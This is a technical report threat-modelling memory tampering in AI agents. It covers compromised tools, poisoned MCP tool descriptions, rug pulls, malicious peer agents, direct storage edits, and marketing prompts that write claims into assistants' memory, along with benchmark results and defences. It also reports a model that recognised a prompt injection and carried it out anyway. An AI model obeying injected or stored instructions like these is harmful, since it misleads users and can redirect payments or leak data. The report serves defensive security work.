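# Threat modelling memory tampering in AI agents: compromised tools, malicious peer agents and direct storage access

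## Agent memory and what it means to tamper with it unnoticed

AI agents keep notes, transcripts and records of earlier work, and later act on them as if they were true. Memory tampering means changing that material, or the messages an agent builds it from, so that the agent later misbehaves. The attacker may control a tool the agent calls, be another agent that exchanges messages with it, or have direct access to the storage. Often nobody notices the tampering, largely because of how an agent learns about its own past.

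### Where an agent's past comes from

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces more text. Developers turn one into an agent by wrapping it in software that can act on its output. Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an LLM agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model requests an action, such as a web search, and the surrounding software, often called the harness, carries it out and returns the result as text. This repeats until the job is done. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, also requires that an agent maintain state across many turns, which the model cannot do alone.

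The model keeps nothing between calls. OpenAI describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells developers in *Using the Messages API* that by default they must send the full conversation history with every request. A chat assistant can use the first question when answering the tenth only because the software has resent the nine earlier exchanges. Both companies will also store the history on their own servers so that developers don't have to resend it, but this changes little for the model, and OpenAI still bills all the earlier text as input.

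A model's message stream is the ordered set of messages it receives: user turns, tool results, messages from other agents and replayed history. Each message carries a role label, but the label alone is weak evidence of who wrote it. Anthropic states that developers can write earlier "assistant" messages themselves, even though these are marked as Claude's own replies. This is useful for giving the model examples, but it also means that an agent's record of its past replies is whatever text the software supplies under that label.

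### Write, retrieve, act

Agent memory is everything an agent stores in one task or session and can read back in a later one. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey from March 2026, models it as a loop of writing, managing and reading. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) splits the life of a memory into six phases, from writing to deletion. Three steps are enough to understand most attacks: the agent writes something down, retrieves it later and acts on it.

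Anthropic's *Memory tool* provides most of the details for this customer service example. An employee tells an agent to remember that a customer, Acme Corp, prefers email follow-ups. The model outputs a request to create or edit a file in its memory directory, and the company's own application writes the change to disk. Weeks later, another employee asks for help with an Acme ticket. Anthropic's interface has already added an instruction to view the memory directory before doing anything else, so the model requests a listing, then the contents of a file it selects. The application returns the text, and the agent drafts an email instead of proposing a phone call.

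Between those two sessions, the file is the only trace of the first conversation. If someone has changed the line about Acme, the model has no earlier copy to compare it with, and Anthropic says that Claude reads whatever text the tool result contains. Ideally, a memory entry (one stored record) has labels for source, time and trust level alongside its content. The format Anthropic recommends for returning a file has a header with the path, followed by numbered lines. It has no field for who wrote a line or when, so developers who want such labels have to add them.

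Text from the message stream also enters memory. Lin and colleagues list four routes: a user's explicit instruction, an automatic summary of a dialogue, an observation of the environment (such as a web page) and sharing between agents. A retrieved entry returns to the stream, where the agent may summarise it into a new entry. Text can go through this cycle many times, and the record of where it came from can be lost.

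Some distortion happens without an attacker. In an experiment by Mao and colleagues (2026), described by Lin and colleagues, a user made a claim in one session and the researchers tested the agent in a new one. The stored notes sometimes expressed the claim with more confidence than the user had, and when the researchers edited the notes, the agents relied on the claim less. *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for memory attacks, includes a related case in which a temporary instruction loses its time limit when it is stored and becomes a standing rule. An odd entry is therefore weak evidence of an attack, since it may just be a bad summary.

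### The forms memory takes

The simplest form of agent memory is the saved conversation thread. OpenAI's version stores messages, tool calls and tool outputs under a persistent identifier, so a developer can resume the thread in another session or on another device. Anthropic lets paying users of its chat app ask Claude to search their past conversations. In both cases, an altered thread would be a false record of what the user asked for and what the agent did in response.

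Agents can also keep memory in notes and files. Anthropic recommends this for software projects that run over many sessions. In the first session, the agent sets up a progress log and a feature checklist, which it reads at the start of each later session. It marks a feature complete only after testing it end to end, because the next session relies on the checklist without rechecking it. If a careless agent or an attacker wrongly marks a feature complete, later sessions will treat it as finished and leave the remaining work undone.

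Files work while there are few of them. For thousands of entries developers often use a vector database, which finds entries by meaning. A separate model converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason to store embeddings: they let an agent retrieve items that are semantically close, and quickly. The software embeds the agent's query too and compares the lists, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

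similarity(q, e) = (q · e) / (‖q‖ ‖e‖)

Here q is the query's embedding and e is the embedding of a stored entry. In top-k retrieval, the software scores the entries and passes the k highest-scoring ones to the model, where k is a small number that the developer sets. For a question about how to reach Acme, it will retrieve the note on email follow-ups even if the two have hardly any words in common.

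The score measures only closeness. *From Storage to Experience* (2026) states that geometric proximity determines relevance, so a false entry worded like the expected question can rank as high as a true one, or higher. If k is three and an attacker adds three entries that are each closer to the query than the genuine note, the note remains unchanged in the database but is not passed to the model. Other systems keep memory in database tables or in graphs of linked facts, where an attacker has to target the links or the search terms.

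Agents also keep logs of past decisions. In the design that *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) examines, the agent retrieves the top-k earlier records, including its own recorded reasoning, and treats them as evidence for its next action. A forged log entry has an advantage over a forged fact here because it looks like a conclusion the agent has already reached.

The last form is the checkpoint, a snapshot of a task in progress. LangGraph, LangChain's widely used software for building agents, saves a checkpoint at each step so that a task can resume after a crash or wait for a person's approval. Developers can also replay a task from an old checkpoint. LangGraph then skips the earlier steps, whose results are already saved, and reruns the later ones, including any calls to outside services, so an agent that sends orders could send the same order twice. Developers can edit the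 saved state as well. LangGraph saves the edit as a new checkpoint, leaves the old one unchanged, and lets the editor choose which step the change appears to come from. These features are useful for debugging, but they give anyone who gains access to them considerable control over the agent's record of its past. Checkpoints belong to a single thread, while LangChain's separate "stores" hold preferences and facts for use across threads, so a bad entry in a store can reach unrelated conversations.

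### Why this differs from an ordinary prompt injection

A prompt injection is text that an attacker places where a model will read it, worded so that the model follows it as an instruction. The classic example is a command hidden in a web page. If the agent stores nothing, the injected text is gone when the session ends, though any damage already done remains. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Always-On Agents* that this greatly simplifies the safety argument for an agent that resets, which is that the agent is behaving well if its current prompt is clean and its current tool calls are authorised. Lasting memory breaks that argument, because a clean prompt today can retrieve text that was injected last month.

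*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) illustrates the sequence with an email agent. Malicious content enters the agent's memory store, and a harmless request later retrieves it and changes what the agent does. *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026) also points out that the manipulated content is absent from the later prompt, so inspecting that prompt reveals nothing. *PerMIT* (2026) cites Trojan Hippo, an attack by Das and colleagues (2026) in which a single untrusted tool call plants a payload that stays dormant until a later session. A defence that examines one turn at a time can detect the planting or the effect, but can't see both together.

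Memory tampering also threatens agents outside the laboratory. In *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), published by the software security non-profit OWASP, a co-lead of OWASP's entry on memory poisoning describes MemoryTrap, a flaw that Cisco researchers found in the coding agent Claude Code. The flaw could turn a routine developer workflow into a persistent prompt injection.

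Attackers often get in by injecting instructions, and the attack lasts because the agent's memory stores its effects. But someone can also tamper with memory without injecting any instruction, by changing a stored date, deleting an entry or restoring last month's copy of the whole store.

Research on memory tampering is recent. In AgentPoison (2024), Chen and colleagues poisoned less than 0.1 per cent of an agent's stored records and succeeded in at least 80 per cent of trials, according to Lin and colleagues. In MINJA (2025), Dong and colleagues needed no access to the store because ordinary queries led agents to write the malicious records themselves. Chu gives the injection success rate as 98.2 per cent, but this measures how often malicious records entered memory, not how often they caused harm. Newer models have since replaced those that both teams tested.

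### What "detected" can mean

When a developer says that a system detects tampering, they may mean that a mathematical check fails, that a filter flags the text, or that a person notices the agent behaving strangely. One of these safeguards can easily detect a change that the others miss.

Mathematical checks use hashes, message authentication codes, digital signatures and hash chains. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. Changing even one character changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different text that matches. But anyone can compute a hash, so an attacker who can rewrite an entry can also rewrite a hash stored next to it. A message authentication code mixes a secret key into the fingerprint, so only someone with the key can produce or check it. A digital signature is made with a private key and verified with a public key, so anyone can check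 it but only the private key's owner can produce it. Hash chains protect the order of entries as well as the entries themselves.

Anthropic runs a check of this kind on the message stream. Some Claude models return an encrypted record of their reasoning, called a "thinking block", which the developer's software sends back with the next request. By 2025, Anthropic had added a signature field to these blocks to verify that Claude had generated them. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a newer scheme that also checks the system prompt, the tools and all messages before the block. If any of these has changed, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to have the affected blocks dropped. The check applies to all accounts using Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, and on several other models to accounts opened since 31 August 2026.

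Anthropic built this check to stop rivals from extracting Claude's reasoning to train their own models, and it has gaps as a defence for memory. Anthropic tells developers who need to delete secrets from a history to remove every thinking block after the first place a secret appears, and Claude then continues without that reasoning. An attacker with the same access to the history could presumably do the same. The check also doesn't help with text that was already false when it arrived. A poisoned note that arrives as a tool result becomes part of the history that later checks protect.

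Content checks examine the text itself for signs of an attack, usually with a classifier or another model. They work better on commands than on false statements, which may contain nothing suspicious. A wrong email address, for example, looks much like a right one. Lin and colleagues cite work by Karunanidhi (2026) in which plain false assertions got past the content screening being tested. Penalising entries from untrusted sources more heavily could recover accuracy, but it could also throw out legitimate evidence.

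The last way to detect tampering, noticing a change in the agent's behaviour, is the least dependable. Lin and colleagues warn that a cluster of slightly biased memories can change an agent's behaviour long before a classifier flags any one of them. Even a plainly wrong answer can be mistaken for an ordinary model error. The agent's reasoning traces might explain why it followed a corrupted memory, but *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* cautions that such traces can be unreliable and vary from model to model.

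*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) goes further and argues that memory integrity is not a detection problem at all, but depends on whether an attacker can launder untrusted content, meaning make it appear to come from a trusted source. This seems right for entries the agent wrote itself, but too strong for edits made without its knowledge. Suppose the Acme file now gives the wrong email address. If an intruder edited the file, an authentication code made when the agent wrote the note will no longer match. If a tool returned the wrong address and the agent saved it, the application computed the code over that address, so the check will pass.

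## Listing who can write to memory and how much power each writer has

Finding out which changes to an agent's memory would go unnoticed has to start with an inventory of every store, message stream and writer. The next steps in the threat model are to mark where text passes from one party's control to another's, state the trusted base (the parts of the system that the attacker is assumed to be unable to touch) and rank the remaining attack routes.

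A hypothetical payments agent in a company's accounts department keeps 40,000 memory entries in a database with a vector index and adds 2,000 a day. It calls a supplier-lookup tool run by an outside firm and receives hand-off summaries from a procurement agent. Before it pays an invoice, it retrieves an entry giving the supplier's verified bank account. Anyone who can change that entry, or get a false one retrieved in its place, can redirect the money.

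Nobody is going to check this memory by hand, because one day's additions would take a person more than 33 hours at a minute per entry. An attacker also doesn't need to change much of it. The AgentPoison attack poisoned less than 0.1 per cent of an agent's records, which here would be fewer than 40 entries, and a thief interested in one supplier might need to poison only one.

### Stores, streams and writers

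The list of stores should have separate lines for the database, the vector index, the backups, and the saved threads and checkpoints of half-finished payments. The vector index is listed separately because an entry with intact text but a wrong embedding may never come up in a search, and the backups because an administrator may restore from them. The message stream carries turns from accounts staff, results from the lookup tool, summaries from the procurement agent and the history that the software replays with each request.

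Next come the writers. "Can write to memory" covers very different amounts of power, so it helps to give each writer a write level:

1. The writer supplies content that the agent may choose to store. The agent decides what to keep and often rewords it.
2. The writer takes part in exchanges that the software stores whole, so the exact wording survives whether or not the agent thought it worth keeping.
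3. The writer calls the memory interface and sets an entry's labels, such as its source, time and trust level.
4. The writer edits storage directly. This includes changing old entries, deleting them and restoring an earlier copy.
5. The writer has level 4 and also controls the signing keys or the anchor, a fingerprint of the store's state kept outside it. False data can then pass at least some of the mathematical checks.

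The scale measures an attacker's power over stored entries, not the harm they can do. A level 1 attacker who gets the agent to save a wrong account number causes the same lost payment as an intruder in the database. The levels also differ in how much of the evidence the attacker controls. After a level 1 attack, a log may still contain the original tool result with its correct source, whereas a level 4 attacker may be able to edit that log.

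Level 3 is easy to underrate. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a common format for memory operations. The caller fills in each entry's source and confidence, and confidence defaults to 1.0, the maximum. The caller can also request human approval, but it is off by default. Unless an operator adds rules that force a review, an attacker with access to this interface could label a false bank account as coming from the bank and skip the review.

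For the payments agent, the writer table might look like this:

| Writer | What it can write | Write level |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier-lookup tool | Results that the agent may save as notes | 1 |
| Suppliers listed in the tool's directory | Text inside those results | 1 |
| Accounts staff | Chat turns, which the software saves whole | 2 |
| Procurement agent | Hand-off summaries, which the software saves whole | 2 |
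| The payments agent | New entries and their labels | 3 |
| Database administrators, or anyone with their passwords | Entries, index and backups | 4 |
| Administrators who also hold the signing keys or control the anchor, if the company uses them | All of the above, plus the checks on it | 5 |

A first draft of the list is most likely to omit the suppliers. Even if the firm that runs the lookup tool is honest and competent, one of the thousands of businesses in its directory may be neither.

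The payments agent's own row also matters because an attacker can gain the agent's level by acting through it. If a poisoned lookup result leads the agent to save an entry marked "verified", a level 1 writer has achieved a level 3 result. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, investigated attacks on the OpenClaw agent and described one that starts with a single piece of injected text. The text causes the agent to run a script that plants lasting instructions in the agent's future system prompts, and the attacker can then send new commands from a remote server. An attacker who can run code on the agent's machine may reach level 4 or 5, depending on what else is stored there. A writer table should therefore record the level each writer starts at and the level it could reach through another writer.

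The same attacker can also start at different levels in different deployments. Suppose criminals take over the firm behind the lookup tool. If the payments agent reads the results and saves what it finds useful, the criminals are at level 1. If the developers archive every tool result in full for later retrieval, the criminals are at level 2. If a developer, to speed up lookups, gives the tool a credential for the memory interface so that it can save supplier records itself, they are at level 3. If the tool runs on the company's server under an account that can write to the database file, they are at level 4. If the signing key is also in a settings file on the same server, they are at level 5. The tool's name and purpose are the same in all five cases, so "compromised tool" is not specific enough for a threat model.

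### Boundaries and the trusted base

A trust boundary is a point where text passes from a party the company doesn't fully control into something the agent relies on. The payments agent has one where lookup results arrive and another where it receives the procurement agent's summaries. A third lies between the agent and the memory interface, because the agent may be acting on injected text, and a fourth is where administrators connect to the database. For each boundary, the developer should write down what the software checks and which labels it attaches.

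*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) sorts sources into trusted, semi-trusted and external. The lookup tool fits the semi-trusted class. The software can prove that a result came from that tool, but an attacker may still have influenced what the tool read. A label saying "from the lookup tool" would then be accurate, but only weak evidence that the account number is right.

The developer should next list the trusted base, which in MemLineage includes the host program, the model's weights, the private signing keys and the anchor of the log. These are reasonable things to trust, but the developer should also write down who can change each one. If the payments company's database administrators also run the server that holds the keys, then the assumption that an attacker can reach the database but not the keys is false for that company.

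### What published threat models leave out

Designers of memory defences also make these choices, and their approaches differ. MemLineage records which earlier entries each new entry came from and blocks sensitive actions that rely on untrusted entries. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* proposes origin-bound authority, in which an entry's power to justify an action depends on the channel it arrived through. In *SAFE-Mem*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) label each stored claim with the uses its source can support. In *MutMem V2*, Saidi (2026) gives outsiders a way to verify the record of what an agent recalled and how its memory changed. Memorywire, the common format, comes with a threat model of six adversaries.

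| Threat model | What it grants the attacker | What it excludes or trusts | Write levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemLineage (Ouyang and Hou) | Control of web pages, documents, tool outputs and messages from an upstream agent; full knowledge of the defence | Inserting raw entries, reading keys, altering the host program or the model | 1–2 |
| Origin-bound authority (*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*) | Control of untrusted content the agent may store, including another user's messages | Forging origin labels, breaking cryptography, using the user's authorisation channel; attacks through memory that agents share | 1–2 |
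| SAFE-Mem (Li and colleagues) | Control of outside material the agent reads; being another user of the same memory | Writing to the store directly, altering other users' turns, forging channel records | 1–2 |
| memorywire (Munirathinam) | Submitting memory writes, controlling one of several stores, editing the database file | False entries from a trusted agent that someone has tricked; insiders who rewrite the audit log | 3–4, with little protection at 4 |
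| MutMem V2 (Saidi) | Control of transport; altering copied evidence | Forging signatures, replacing every outside anchor; whether the content is true | 4, but only for copied evidence |

None of these works uses this scale, so this report assigned the write levels, and some fit only loosely. For example, MemLineage also signs its entries, so it should catch some direct edits even though the attacker in its threat model can't make them.

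In the table, MemLineage, origin-bound authority and SAFE-Mem assume the storage is sound and focus on what gets into it. MutMem V2 focuses on whether the record is genuine, and Saidi says that cryptographic integrity does not make remembered content true. Running one defence of each kind would probably be better than running either alone, but only if an attacker who breaks one defence's assumptions can't also reach what the other relies on. For example, if every key is on the database server, one intrusion could defeat both.

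A defence can look complete because its threat model leaves out an attacker. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* reports no successful attacks, direct or laundered, on eight frontier models in 2026. Suppose the payments company puts the lookup tool on its list of trusted tools, and criminals take over the firm that runs it. When a member of staff asks about a supplier, the tool returns the criminals' account number, and the software labels the result as trusted because it came through the trusted channel. The design includes a safeguard that requires confirmation from two independent trusted parties, which the paper argues limits the damage from any one compromised channel. But in the published algorithm, the safeguard applies only when an untrusted entry supports the value. This case involves no untrusted entry, so the payment goes through.

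This doesn't contradict the paper's result, which depends on correct channel labels, and the paper names a fully compromised trusted tool as the main remaining risk. But someone who read only the figure of zero would not know that the test didn't cover the company's most exposed supplier of data. With any reported success rate, it is better to ask which rows of one's own writer table the tested attacker could have occupied.

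Memorywire's threat model includes an adversary it doesn't yet stop, someone with write access to the database file who wants to hide an earlier deletion. The program only adds rows to its audit log, but this is a convention in its code, and Munirathinam concedes that anyone who can write to the file can delete those rows. He plans to chain them together with hashes in a later version.

A threat model can also exclude some kinds of damage. MemLineage and origin-bound authority guard consequential actions such as payments. Neither is meant to stop a false memory from leading the payments agent to tell a manager that a supplier is reliable, even if the manager then approves the contract. SAFE-Mem covers answers as well as actions.

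### Checking the inventory against OWASP and MITRE

Public catalogues of attacks are useful mainly for finding rows that the table lacks. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) is OWASP's current list, introduced in December 2025, and three of its ten risks bear directly on the payments agent. ASI04, agentic supply chain vulnerabilities, covers components such as tools that attackers poison while the system is running. ASI06 is memory and context poisoning, and ASI07 is insecure communication between agents.

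Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes ASI06 as the poisoning of document stores, memory or context windows to plant false knowledge or trigger hidden behaviour. This description doesn't specify how the poisoned content gets in, so a developer could consider the risk covered after adding a filter for injected text, without ever checking who has the database password. The guide attributes ASI07 to missing encryption, authentication or semantic validation (checking what a message means as well as who sent it). Encryption and authentication would keep outsiders out of the channel between the procurement agent and the payments agent, but they wouldn't stop an attacker who already controls the procurement agent, because its messages are properly encrypted and really do come from it.

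MITRE's ATLAS is a larger catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, and it changes faster. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that it has moved to monthly releases and gained more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques in one phase of work, so a mapping made a year ago is probably out of date.

MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* (AML.T0080) is the central entry for memory. It describes an attacker manipulating the context that an agent's model uses in order to change its behaviour persistently, and has separate sub-techniques for memory and conversation threads. MITRE's *Thread* adds two details that a table of writers could easily miss: someone who has stolen a user's API keys can put instructions straight into that user's threads, and poisoning a shared thread may affect everyone who shares it.

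Two more MITRE entries divide up the lookup tool's risks. *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* covers compromising a tool that the agent already uses, by altering its parameters, description, hidden logic or output destination. *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* covers planting content where an uncompromised tool will find it. These match the first two rows of the writer table, the tool and the suppliers listed in it. They need different safeguards because vetting the tool's code doesn't protect against a false listing.

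The memory sub-technique covers less than its name suggests. According to its entry in PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of the catalogue, attackers add memories through direct or indirect prompt injection, because ordinary conversation controls what the agent remembers. This describes levels 1 and 2 well, but a developer who relied on this entry alone would miss an administrator who edits a row or restores last month's backup.

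Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, tried to measure such gaps. They scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems, and OWASP's agentic work came first with 65.3 per cent. The scoring appears to run from 1 to 3. If so, a framework that ignored every threat would still get about 33 per cent, and OWASP's score wouldn't mean that it covers nearly two thirds of the threats. They also report that no framework achieved majority coverage of any of their nine threat categories. They used generative AI to draft the threat list and had a specialist review it, so the exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight. The overall finding still fits the individual entries, which show that a team needs its own inventory even if a checklist prompts it to make one.

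### Ranking routes by what attackers have actually done

To rank the routes, a developer needs to know roughly how often attackers use each one, but the evidence is poor. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, which counts the context that agents get from tools as one target of poisoning, checked analyst reports and surveys and found none that gave a figure for how often poisoning happens.

The best evidence that people tamper with memory in practice comes from marketing. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts that tried to write promotional claims into AI assistants' memory. They came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including a security vendor. The usual method was a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt that asked for a summary and told the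 assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Free software for making these buttons was available, which probably explains how quickly the practice spread.

Microsoft counted attempts here. It says their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour others had reported in its own Copilot. The study therefore shows that dozens of ordinary companies were willing to do this, but not how often it worked.

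This method is a problem for defences that decide how far to trust text by the channel it arrives through. The company wrote the text, but it arrived as the user's own turn. SAFE-Mem gives the user's turns the highest authority and assumes that an attacker can't alter them. Unless the software distinguishes typed text from text that a link filled in, the company's instruction would get that authority too. The most common real attack on record may therefore fall outside SAFE-Mem's threat model.

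Researchers have demonstrated attacks closer to those the payments agent could face. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes an August 2026 test in which the security company Forcepoint targeted a travel assistant. The assistant's browser tool fetched a web page, and a separate program extracted all the text, including text hidden from human readers. The assistant saved the hidden text as a trusted fact and later recommended the attacker's fake travel provider. Forcepoint says an attacker could also plant fake vendors and fake approval chains this way. The attack didn't require compromising the browser tool, so it is a level 1 attack, the kind a dishonest supplier could try through a directory listing.

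In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler of Cisco says that a single poisoned memory object could spread across sessions, users and subagents through MemoryTrap, a Claude Code flaw that has since been fixed. A store that several agents read should therefore rank higher, even if few people can write to it.

ATLAS grades its techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realized, which gives a rough ranking. A copy of the catalogue from April 2026, insidejob's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, grades tool poisoning as realized, meaning it has been observed in real attacks. PromptRiskDB's copy from May 2026 still grades memory poisoning as demonstrated, three months after Microsoft published its findings. Perhaps MITRE did not count marketers as attackers, or the entry was out of date. OWASP's launch post describes all ten of its categories as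 "not theoretical risks". It gives example incidents for supply chain attacks and memory poisoning, but none for insecure communication between agents.

For the payments agent, the lookup tool ranks first because its results reach memory without a break-in, anyone with a directory listing can influence them, and both real cases and demonstrations involve this kind of route. The procurement agent ranks second. There is less public evidence of attacks through peer agents, but the software stores the procurement agent's summaries whole, and they concern the suppliers the payments agent is about to pay.

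Direct access to storage ranks third on likelihood because it requires stolen credentials or a dishonest insider. It would rank first on damage because it exposes all 40,000 entries, the index and the backups. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Microsoft found its 50 prompts by searching links in email, which could not reveal an edited database row.

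## What a compromised tool can change

Suppose the criminals have taken over the firm behind the payments agent's lookup tool and want the agent to pay a supplier's invoices into their own bank account. What they can do to the agent's memory depends on which of four positions the tool holds, listed from weakest to strongest.

| Position of the tool | Write level | What the attacker can alter | What a log would show |
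|---|---|---|---|
| It returns results that the agent may summarise into memory | 1, or 2 if the software archives results whole | The facts the agent receives | The false result under its true source, if the company logs results |
| The software loads its description into the agent's context | 1, with a route to 3 through the agent | How the agent uses its tools and what it chooses to save | Ordinary calls and ordinary writes by the agent |
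| It has permission to write entries | 3 | New entries and their labels | Which credential made the write, if the interface records that; otherwise only the source the tool declared |
| It is the memory service | 4, or 5 if it also holds the signing keys or controls the anchor | Every entry, and the answer to every search | The service's own log, which the attacker controls |

Most tools hold the first two positions at once, simply by being connected.

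### Results that the agent may save

In the weakest position, the criminals can put a false account number in a lookup result and hope the agent saves it. According to *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026), the attack succeeds only if it gets through all three steps: writing, retrieval and action. The agent might save the supplier's address but not the account number, or the search might also return the genuine entry, giving the agent two conflicting numbers and a reason to ask someone.

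When the agent rewords the tool's output before storing it, the attack is less reliable but harder to investigate, because someone who searches the database for the tool's exact wording may find nothing.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes two routes into memory besides explicit instructions and automatic summaries. The agent may follow a standing policy in its system prompt, such as saving anything relevant, or it may turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. A false account number can enter memory through a standing policy or a summary without a hidden command, because a payments agent is supposed to treat a supplier's bank details as relevant.

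In June 2026 Dash and colleagues reported an average attack success rate of 50.46 per cent across two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. They counted an attack as successful if the attacker's content, or a close paraphrase, ended up in the memory store, so the figure mostly measures how often attacks get written to memory. The agent that read and wrote memory more aggressively was easier to poison. They also note that these systems typically don't check what the model decides to save before saving it.

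The attacker can plant a rule as well as a fact. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), a user gives an agent an outside document and asks a harmless question about it. The agent may store a rule hidden in the document as if it were the user's preference. When the user later asks it to create a calendar event, the agent adds the attacker's account as an attendee, which leaks personal information.

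If the company logs raw tool results, an investigator can trace the bad payment to the lookup tool by comparing the memory entry with what the tool returned. The company has to set up this logging itself, because the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, does not require it, according to *ChainWatch* (2026). Without a log, the investigator has only the agent's own note, which may not show where the claim came from. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes how memory products can drop a claim's source, a form of laundering, when they condense conversations into standalone facts.

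### Descriptions the agent reads first

When a session starts, an MCP client asks each connected server for its tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a specification of the inputs. The software then copies the description word for word into the model's context so that the agent can choose which tool to use. An attacker who controls the description can therefore influence the agent before anyone calls the tool, and sometimes even if the agent never calls it.

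The criminals could rewrite the description of the payments agent's lookup tool so that the agent treats the firm's account numbers as already verified and saves them with that label. A log of calls and writes would show a routine lookup followed by a routine note written by the agent, but not the description that caused the false label.

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) ran the newest large test of poisoned tools in July 2026 and reported it in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*. They ran 45 attack scenarios against 18 models in 12 configurations, which consisted of eleven agent frameworks (software for building agents) and one bare API. Each agent had access to working, legitimate tools, a malicious server and a folder containing a planted secret. The user asked for something harmless, and the researchers checked whether the agent read the secret or tried to contact the attacker.

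The overall attack success rate was 22.9 per cent, but it varied widely by model. It was 0.4 per cent for Claude Fable 5 (2 of 465 attacks), 1.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, 12.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 49.7 per cent for Amazon Nova Pro. Rates varied less between configurations, with nine of the 12 falling between 23.4 and 26.1 per cent. None of the 12 was designed to check tool descriptions. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6 per cent, largely because it refuses to load two tools with the same name, which happened to block 14 of the scenarios.

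About half of the successes were calls to one of the malicious server's own tools, which recorded the attempt and sent nothing further. The researchers independently confirmed that the secret had reached the attacker in 12.1 per cent of successes. They also report an ASR of 11.5 per cent for scenarios they call memory poisoning, but every trial was a single interaction, so this figure doesn't measure how often a false entry survives into a later session and changes what the agent does there.

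Claude Sonnet 5 was vulnerable in only 10 trials, but in four of them it identified the attack as a prompt injection and still carried it out. A company that logs its agent's reasoning could find such cases afterwards by searching for the warning, but the warning is not a reliable way to prevent them.

In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They tested seven finished applications, including Claude Desktop and Cursor, and argue that resistance depends more on the choice of application than on the choice of model. But six of the seven applications used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the test can show that applications differ, but not that they differ more than models do. The two studies also looked at different kinds of software. Finished applications often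 have approval dialogs, which a bare framework may lack.

Those dialogs offer less protection than they appear to. Five of the seven applications did not automatically check descriptions, and users rarely see a full description. Huang and colleagues found that the approval dialogs in Claude Desktop and Cline displayed every input to a tool, but users had to scroll sideways to read long ones. People who approve dozens of calls a day are unlikely to scroll through long inputs.

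Automatically scanning tool descriptions helps somewhat. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looks for instructions, encoded text and unusual length, and it rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios. It also flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, mostly because they legitimately named another tool. Some of the attacks it missed were worded as company policy, and others arrived in tool results, which it did not scan.

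### How an approved tool turns hostile

Suppose the payments company carefully reviews the lookup tool in January and finds nothing wrong. In June, the criminals take over the firm that runs the tool and change what its server sends. The company's approval is still on file, but it was based on how the tool behaved in January.

Security researchers call this a rug pull. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists several forms. The operator can replace the tool's description after an audit, redirect the tool to another server or add a back door to its code without changing the interface. Someone can also compromise a software component that the tool depends on, and the operator may not know. An attacker can also make many small changes, none of which looks alarming by itself.

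MCP makes this easy because, as *MCPThreatHive* (2026) explains, it has no way to pin a tool's description to a version or identify it by a fingerprint of its content. The client also has no built-in way to notice a change. Earlier app stores had a similar problem. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) cites a study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's Alexa, which found that developers could change a skill's behaviour on their own servers after Amazon had approved it.

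Some evidence suggests that agents are more easily fooled by a familiar tool than by a new one. In *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested 32 cases of poisoned descriptions on eight models, all now old, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, attacks that added a new tool succeeded 82.8 per cent of the time, and attacks that altered an existing one succeeded 95.2 per cent. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to something like human trust in familiar things. That may be right, but they also worded the two kinds of attack differently, disguising the instructions in existing tools as routine maintenance, which could explain some of the gap.

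The agents also completed the user's request in more than 90 per cent of cases for every model. An employee who asked for a supplier's details would usually get them and would have no obvious reason to suspect anything.

Detecting a changed description is technically simple. Shaikh and Montaruli recommend storing a hash of each tool's description and input specification when the client first receives them, then comparing it with the hash of each new version and raising an alert if they differ. The configurations they tested request the list of tools at most once per session, so the company would have to keep the hashes between sessions to have two versions to compare. Legitimate updates also change the hash, so someone would have to review those updates.

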